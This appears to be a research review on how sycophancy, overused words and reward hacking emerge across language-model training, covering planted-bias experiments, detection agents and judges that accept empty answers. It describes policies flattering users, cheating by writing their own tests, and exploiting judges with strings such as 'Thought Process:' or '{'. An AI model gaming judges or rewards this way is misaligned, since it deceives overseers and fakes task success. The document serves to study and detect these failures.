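In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced a widely used test in which users describe their background and beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran this test, SycEval and ELEPHANT on three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues back. The user's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to a cited source. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving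 personal advice reassures users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | Supervised | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
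| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The forms of sycophancy changed differently over training. Giving in to a rebuttal was most common in the base models and fell with supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy in personal advice rose by 27 to 35 points during the same stage. Matching the user's opinion was present in the base models and then grew. However, the test for it offers two options, so a model that ignored the user would score about 50% if the stated views were evenly split.

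After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 2.2 points in preference training and by 11.7 points in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A comparison that stops at preference training would leave out most of this increase.

Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal direction in each model that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers note that this suggests but doesn't prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy.

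Other measurements show a larger effect from preference training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then responded with one of 11 short objections. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed level in the final stage. On SycEval, the same model's result had risen only from 60.5% to 63.8% at DPO.

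The type of pressure may explain much of the difference. SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, and they already overturned most correct answers before preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that yielding to a bare challenge is largely absent in base models and appears after later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim moves it and how confident it was to begin with, and that later training mostly changes the confidence. SycEval scores could therefore have fallen between the base and supervised models because the models became more confident in their answers, without becoming less deferential.

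### Flattery carried over by ordinary-looking answers

OLMo 3's rise in flattery at DPO is odd, because the preference data contain almost nothing that looks like flattery. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of which contain sycophantic agreement.

They traced most of the rise to pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. No judge compared these answers. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The reward that best explains such labels is

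$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where *p<sub>C</sub>* and *p<sub>R</sub>* are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model give to an answer *y*. Training on these pairs thus rewards whatever makes the large model different from the small one, including habits that the prompts never bring out.

Blank and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when the large model's answers were preferred and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were, compared with 12% before training. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. Larger teachers were often more capable as well as more sycophantic, so part of this correlation may reflect the gap in ability.

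Tülu 3 supports the explanation. Its developers had GPT select answers from a varied pool of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

As with the goblins, a habit passed from one model to another through the first model's outputs. A search for "goblin" finds the examples to remove, but here the signal was spread across the dataset, so removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had flagged made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of that increase came from the contrast with the weaker model.

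### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a released model developed much faster. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. By April 27 the company had concluded the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. In its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

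OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example shows how a modest change in the mix could have this effect. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 1.5. With weights of 70% and 30%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.25 points. With equal weights, it raises the total by 0.25 points, so training now favors flattery even though neither judge has changed. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither the weights nor any measurements by training step.

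The company's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The trial served as a gold score, but it probably shared the reward's bias, since both relied on what users liked in the moment.

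It is less clear how much people prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three datasets and found that the more agreeable answer was preferred only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. But for moral claims that were wrong, the difference in Chatbot Arena reached 23.4 points. A reward built from ordinary users' votes could therefore favor flattery in some of the cases where it matters most.

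OpenAI also said that memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, placing a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The profiles were synthetic, but the result suggests that a model can become more flattering after release without further training.

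### "Delve" and other overused words

The goblin habit had an identifiable reward, while human feedback is the suspected cause of the overuse of "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6.

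The second ratio, an increase of more than 8,000%, is imprecise because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a corpus of 2.3 million words. The list of words that rose fastest also includes "radar" and "theanine", which were probably just topics of a few abstracts. The overall pattern is more reliable, since 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had listed as overused by language models were more common in Instruct than in the base model.

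Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants in Global South countries, where AI companies often hire annotators, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless ones. Participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

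A preference too slight for any annotator to notice could still produce a large change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the wordier version by e<sup>1.9</sup>, or almost seven. With a coefficient of 0.03, the factor is about 25. This is the effect for a whole abstract containing many such words, and the bonus for any one word would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the reward model matches the human preference exactly, but the reward models in earlier sections often exaggerated it.

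The experiment doesn't cover "delve" because Juzek and Ward removed versions with the best-known AI words, which readers have learned to recognize. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had already suggested that evaluators treat "delve" differently from other overused words. The same may be starting to happen with "nuanced", the word with the largest measured growth. The wordier version won only 46.6% of the pairs in which it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the remaining pairs, so these raters seem to have disliked the word.

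Comparing two finished models also can't show at which stage the words appeared. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to preference training because instruction tuning isn't known to cause word overuse. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a reason to doubt that reasoning. Fine-tuning examples often come from earlier models and carry over any words those models overuse.

### Growth in one run and growth across releases

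Within a single run, the policy, the judge and the prompts are known, so a curve such as the one for inappropriate agreement is fairly easy to interpret. Across releases, almost everything changes at once. For example, mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 traffic dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, the average would have fallen by about two-thirds even if the model had not changed.

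Slow growth across releases is also easy to overlook if each release is compared only with its predecessor, because the baseline resets every time. If a word appears in one of 10,000 answers and each release multiplies its frequency by 2.75, the increase that OpenAI measured for "goblin" after GPT-5.1, the word appears in about 21 of 10,000 answers after three releases. No release adds more than 0.14 percentage points, and there may be nothing alarming in any single training run. Growth compounds in the same way in iterative training that replaces the reference model each round.

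The GPT-4o update shows that judge-favored features can also grow abruptly from one release to the next. Users noticed the increased flattery within days, because flattery affects a large share of conversations and people respond to it. An increase in the use of a rare word is much harder to notice.

Developers could run the same prompts through every release and compare each one with both the previous release and a much older model. Knowing what to count is harder, since OpenAI's first check included goblins only because an employee had happened to see a few. Juzek and Ward's method avoids this problem by comparing the frequency of every word in two models' outputs, but it needs a lot of text. If a model mentioned goblins once in 10,000 answers, 100,000 answers would contain only about ten mentions.

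## Planted biases: experiments in which the onset is known

OpenAI noticed the goblins first and then worked backward to the reward that encouraged them. Researchers can also start from the reward by giving the judge a known preference, training a policy against that judge, and recording when the policy picks up the preference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment for such experiments. A policy is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of giving better answers.

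### How CHERRL works

CHERRL scores every answer twice. A clean judge marks it against a rubric and gives a score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for one chosen feature and returns *b* = 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}=J_{\mathrm{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where the bonus α is 0.5 in the main runs. Since the two parts are recorded separately, the clean score can serve as a gold score. Without a planted bias, investigators need another judge for this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, and the medical and science runs discussed later also do without planted biases.

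"Clean" only means that the score contains no planted bonus. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases. As a check, two of the researchers used the clean judge's rubrics to grade answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with GRPO on one of two datasets. VerInstruct, introduced in *VerIF* (2025), pairs English instructions with signals for checking whether an answer follows them. HealthBench consists of open-ended medical questions with rubrics. Wang and colleagues planted four biases:

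- **Words.** On VerInstruct the bonus went to "empower" and related words, and on HealthBench to closings such as "feel free to ask".
- **Tone.** The judge favored blessings and polite or reassuring closings.
- **Format.** The answer had to have an explicit three-part structure.
- **Self-praise.** The answer had to commend itself, for instance by stating that it met the user's needs.

With one bias per run, this made eight runs.

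### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset from two signals: the average gap between the proxy and clean scores, and the feature's share among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99. They smooth both over five steps and look for the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they try 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They take the most frequent of the 12 results as the onset and use the earliest and latest as the bounds of an interval around it.

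Six of the eight runs had an onset. The last column gives the odds ratio, which measures how the feature related to good answers early in training. The next part explains this measure.

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
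| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In the other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean scores stayed close together until the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to find in the available time. The simple model also predicts that rare features take a long time to start growing, but nobody extended the runs to see whether these features would eventually grow.

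A feature staying flat in one run is weak evidence that it won't grow in others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model trained on its own judgments of its answers learned to inflate the judge's score in three of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

The planted biases also affected quality on separate tests. Training without a bonus raised Qwen3-4B's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3. The score fell to 27.3 with a bonus for words or format and to 23.7 with a bonus for self-praise. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score ended at 44.4 with a bonus for words and 43.2 with a bonus for tone, both slightly above the untrained model's, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

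As in the other studies in this report, the onset is the step at which the feature has become fairly common. The proxy score is the clean score plus the bonus, so the gap always equals 0.5 times the share of answers in which the second judge finds the feature. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers have it, whether the clean score is rising or falling, so the onset rule doesn't measure quality.

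The second signal favors answers with the feature, because an answer that gets the bonus counts as high-scoring if its clean score is at least 0.49, while an answer without the bonus needs at least 0.99. The feature can therefore be much more common among high-scoring answers than among all answers.

The two signals can also differ widely in timing. On VerInstruct, the format feature's share passed 20% at around step 171, but the run's onset is step 301 because the gap took much longer to reach its threshold. The abstract of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* posted in June 2026 described "precise identification" of the onset. A later version drops the word "precise", which seems right because the interval for this run covers 142 steps.

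### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset by how often each feature appeared in good answers at the start. They took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any feature had taken off, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. With *B* for "the answer has the feature" and *T* for "the answer is successful", the odds ratio is

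$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid T)\big)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\big)}$$

Suppose 5 of 100 successful answers and 9 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 5 to 95 (0.053) for successful answers and 9 to 91 (0.099) for unsuccessful ones, so the odds ratio is 0.53, as in the VerInstruct run. If self-praise were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1.

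The proposed mechanism is that training makes successful answers more probable even without the bonus, so a feature that often appears in them spreads with them as well as through its own bonus. If a feature appears mostly in poor answers, its bonus must first outweigh their low clean scores.

The main runs fit this account. Within each dataset, the feature with the highest odds ratio had the earliest onset and the one with the lowest had the latest. If the order were random, both datasets would show this pattern one time in 36. Across all six runs, the order of onsets differs slightly from the order of odds ratios, because words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

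Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They write that the relation between odds ratio and onset held throughout, but at both bonuses the setting with the higher odds ratio took off much later. At 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and took off at step 316, while words on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 and took off at step 133. At 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were steps 262 and 70. Computing the ratio over the first 30 steps instead of 60 gives format the higher ratio at all three bonuses.

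Comparing features across datasets may be unfair. But the extra runs cover only one feature per dataset, so at these other bonuses no comparison within a dataset could support the claim either. The extra runs do give an idea of the noise. The odds ratio for words on HealthBench varied between 0.79 and 0.91 from run to run, a range as wide as some of the differences between features in the table.

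The odds ratio also seems too small to explain such large differences in timing. In the example above, 36% of the answers with self-praise succeeded (5 of 14), compared with 51% of those without it (95 of 186). Even if every failure lowered the clean score by a full point, self-praise would lower it by 0.15 points on average, leaving 0.35 of the 0.5 bonus. Under the simple model, self-praise would then take about 1.4 times as long to take off, but on VerInstruct it took off about four times as late as the favored words.

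Another problem is that the odds ratio pools answers to different prompts, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. If a model tends to praise itself on hard prompts, self-praise will have a low odds ratio even if it doesn't affect the quality of any answer.

### How common the feature is at the start

A more likely explanation for most of the difference is how often the untrained policy used each feature. Wang and colleagues don't report this frequency for the individual runs. Few models praise their own answers unprompted, but many end medical advice with a reassuring phrase. Lyu and colleagues found that onset depended on how often the policy sampled a pattern and how often the judge accepted it (see the next section).

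Another planted-bias experiment varied the starting frequency of the rewarded feature. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using one word. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
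|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer to take off, but the time grew more slowly than 1/*p*. "Midnight" was five times as common as "copper" at the start, and "copper" took 2.5 times as long to take off. This is closer to the 1/√*p* relation that the simple model gives for GRPO with its normalization.

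The frequencies of the rarest words are rough estimates. All the shares in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, so they probably come from a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be several times higher or lower.

The word "Tuesday" was very rare before training, but by step 100 it appeared in 47.7% of stories. Prime Intellect concludes that rare features spread slowly but that none is too rare to spread. This conclusion rests on one run with one very rare word, which had appeared at least once before training. In the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, rare actions often failed to spread.

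The task also affected the timing. In a second set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver", and the visible part of the reward came from checks such as "no commas" or "exactly five sentences". The runs differed only in how these checks counted toward the score.

| Visible reward | Steps until half the answers had "silver" |
|---|---|
| Pass every check (almost never achieved) | 38 |
| Only the easiest check (always passed) | 47 |
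| Pass any one check (always passed) | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 77 |

The word spread fastest when nearly every answer got the same visible score because the task was either too hard or too easy. The hidden word was then almost the only thing that distinguished one answer from another. When the policy could still improve at the task, the visible score also distinguished answers, and the word spread more slowly. A feature could therefore have different onsets on VerInstruct and HealthBench even if the policy initially used it equally often on both.

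The effect also appears in programming tasks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems in which the model could cheat, mostly by writing its own tests. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheat. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. With the same starting policy, onset also varied with the learning rate, prompt order and number of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt could make onset earlier, presumably because the policy was more likely to find a rare cheat.

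Deng and colleagues also measured how much onset varies by chance. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and compared the median onset of five runs with that of the other five. The two medians differed by 24% on average, and single runs would usually vary more. If the CHERRL runs are similarly noisy, a repeat could easily reverse the order of the two onsets for the word bias, at step 91 on HealthBench and step 116 on VerInstruct. Self-praise began at steps 460 and 478, too much later for noise of this size to explain.

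### Features that are hard to write

Features usually spread quickly after onset. In five of the six CHERRL runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) within 100 steps. The exception was format on VerInstruct.

Wang and colleagues suspected that a rigid three-part format is hard for a 4-billion-parameter model to produce. To test this, they asked the untrained model for each feature directly and had the corresponding judge check the answers. The model produced the favored words in 100% of trials, the tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the format in 66%. They argue that how early a feature starts to spread depends on its relation to good answers, and how fast it then spreads depends on how easily the model can write it.

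They also measured how the size of the bonus affected the feature's spread. The table shows the step at which the feature's share first passed each level.

| Bonus | Words on HealthBench: 20% | 60% | Format on VerInstruct: 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 169 | 312 |

Format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the bonus. The favored words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. Under the simple model, they would have reached 30% in the first 6 to 10 of those steps, so format took at least 14 times as long to make the same rise.

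The difficulty of writing the format doesn't fully explain this. A policy that succeeds in 66% of its attempts at the three-part structure earns two-thirds of the bonus on average, which should slow growth by a factor of about 1.5. The policy may well succeed less often when no prompt describes the structure, but the experiment didn't measure that.

The format curves are also suspiciously alike. The share of three-part answers reached 20% at step 169 to 171 every time, even when the bonus was more than tripled. If the bonus had driven the growth, that increase should have moved the curve, as it did for words. Three-part answers may have become more common for some other reason, such as the clean judge favoring them, with the bonus contributing little. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on VerInstruct without any bonus. Counting three-part answers throughout that run would show whether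 the same growth occurs there.

For words, a larger bonus shortened the wait, but by less than the simple model's 1/*d* rule predicts. The wait was 139 steps at a bonus of 0.3, so the rule predicts 83 steps at 0.5 and 42 at 1.0, but the measured waits were 93 and 80. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could explain the difference, because a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight has the feature and the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bonus contributes about 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 units of credit at the three sizes, and the predicted waits at 0.5 and 1.0 become 97 and 72 steps. The group size and the spread of the clean scores are assumptions, so the close match may be partly luck.

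A feature's ease of writing and its onset are also harder to separate than the account suggests. Format's onset came late, 130 steps after its share passed 20%, partly because format grew slowly. Only one feature was hard to write, and it spread in only one run, so the link between difficulty and speed remains a plausible guess.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Ordinary training has no planted bonus to track, and developers may not know which feature to count. Wang and colleagues used the six runs with a known onset to test whether a language model could find the onset from the logs. Their detection agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can read samples, run its own Python analyses and keep notes on its hypotheses.

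In successful searches, the agent first compared answers from early, middle and late in the run and picked out a suspicious habit. It then counted how often the habit appeared at different steps, narrowed down when it became more common, and read that part of the run closely.

They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three examples of the policy's reasoning and answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. All three ran on Qwen3.5-plus in the results below.

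| Run | Onset and interval | Detection agent | Claude Code | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

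The detection agent came within 16 steps of the onset in five runs. In the format run, it was 82 steps late but still inside the wide interval. Claude Code also found all six habits, but its errors totaled 198 steps, compared with 120 for the detection agent. With Anthropic's own models, Claude Code's errors totaled between 269 and 420 steps.

The step-by-step monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it doesn't compare answers over time. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself. The problem is visible only when one sees that such endings were uncommon at step 50 and almost universal by step 150.

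This explanation is convincing, but the test doesn't isolate it, because the monitor also read far less. The monitor saw 48 answers per run and used about 0.1 million tokens, while the detection agent used 1.7 million. Testing a monitor that reads as much as the agent but still judges each step separately would show how much the comparison over time contributes. Both cost little, about 5 cents per run for the agent and 0.3 cents for the monitor.

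Comparing only the start and end of a run isn't enough to date an onset. In a trial with an older Qwen model, the agent compared the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct words run and correctly recognized the habit, but it reported the onset as step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116. The agent made similar errors in several runs when the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls.

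The agent may date an onset accurately but name the wrong cause, which would lead a developer who acted on the label to correct the wrong feature. It placed the onset of the "feel free" closings at step 86, five steps early, but labeled the habit as inflated length, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. A version built on another Qwen model was off by one step on the onset of self-praise on HealthBench, but described the habit as a formatting template.

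Researchers can also use logs to find habits that nobody planted. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined summaries written by a language model with features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool used in the earlier GSM8K study. One feature that stood out was a tendency to send duplicate messages. The reward in those runs included 0.02 points for every message sent during certain phases.

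The most important missing figure for everyday use is the false-alarm rate. All six runs in the CHERRL test contained a planted habit that took off, so an agent that always reported a problem would have been right every time. The two runs in which nothing happened and the runs trained without a bonus would be a natural way to measure this rate, since a reliable detector should find no planted habit in any of them.

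## Sudden takeover by empty answers that a judge accepts

In the CHERRL runs, the policy still answered each question while it learned the feature the judge favored. Other policies stop answering altogether because the judge marks a string with no content as correct.

Empty answers can take over even when the judge has the correct answer. In most of the runs below, the judge decides whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. Some of the judges also see the question. The policy gets one point for a match and nothing otherwise. Developers use language models as judges here because fixed rules often reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4.

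### Two training runs that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, answer length dropped sharply to under 30 tokens, while the KL distance from the reference model surged. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Nearly all its other answers were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct.

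The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but this penalty is small for a very short answer. Suppose the reference model gives "Thought Process:" as its whole answer once in a million times, and the trained policy does so almost every time. The penalty on that answer is 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14. The answer gets a full point whenever the judge accepts it, so it then raises the net reward on any question that the policy would otherwise get wrong.

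Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tracked both the proxy score and the gold score through such a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker scored each answer, and a language model then rechecked the answers it rejected. For the gold score, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

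In one run, the second opinion came from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. The proxy and gold scores stayed close together until about step 450. The proxy score then surged, and the gold score fell steeply toward the end of the run. With the same judge, the scores separated at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and about step 200 on general science questions.

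The judge had wrongly accepted both single-character answers, such as "{", and long stretches of gibberish from the policy. Gibberish makes answers longer, so a monitor that checks only for a drop in length, like the drop in Zhao and colleagues' run, could miss a takeover by gibberish.

The collapse is also easy to miss in a table of final results. The first run's best checkpoint, which came before the collapse, averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, slightly above the 55.0% for a run that used rules alone.

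### Which judges accept empty answers

After their run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers on a range of judges. The table shows how often some judges accepted two of these answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH).

| Judge | "Thought process:", GSM8K | "Thought process:", MATH | One blank space, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.9% | 87.8% | 70.0% |
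| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 86.5% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.7% | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 22.3% | 29.0% |
| o1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 23.8% | 57.7% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion, which had a low error rate and agreed well with GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference.

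Results from hiding the question from the judge support this explanation. Without the question, the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate for the ten strings fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation fits mathematics better than other subjects. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote did not reliably lower acceptance. It cut the rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one dataset of mixed subjects but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

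Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted each tested string at most 2.9% of the time and still agreed well with human graders. However, these tests used fixed strings, and a policy in training may find others that the judge accepts.

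Newer judges can have the same weakness. In a 2026 audit by Lyu and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" as an answer to 84.7% of problems. The related Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string more than 1.5% of the time.

### Predicting which string takes over

A policy won't necessarily exploit a judge that often accepts empty answers. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against their small judge as it was before they fine-tuned it. In tests, this judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, but the policy showed no sign of exploiting either. They suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

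Lyu and colleagues propose a more specific explanation: training can only reinforce a string that the policy already writes sometimes. They define a string's exposure as the number of rewarded copies expected per training step,

$$x=N\,p\,a$$

where *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the string, and *a* is the judge's acceptance rate. With 256 answers per step, a string that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

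To test this, they needed a policy that wrote such strings often enough, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced only 19 in 174,760 answers. They therefore took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers, and fine-tuned it on the result. They made three versions of this data, rotating each kind's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. The same string could thus be common in one starting policy and rare in another, while the judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same.

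The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges and no KL penalty. Thirty-three runs started from a seeded policy and three from an unseeded one. Some runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and others used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

Every ten steps, the policy wrote 200 test answers. Each test measured the share of answers that matched a given pattern and that the judge wrongly accepted. Onset is the first of two consecutive tests in which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value. This definition marks onset earlier than the one in CHERRL, which required the feature in at least 16% of answers.

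In all 12 runs that had an onset, the first string to take off was the one with the highest exposure. That string also had the highest acceptance rate in six of these runs and was the most common in two. Exposure's advantage over acceptance rate is smaller when the test covers every string in the core runs, including strings that never took off, with AUCs of 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for acceptance rate alone.

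The results also help explain why one of the two small judges was exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. But the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), so choosing a judge by accuracy would have selected the one that was easier to exploit.

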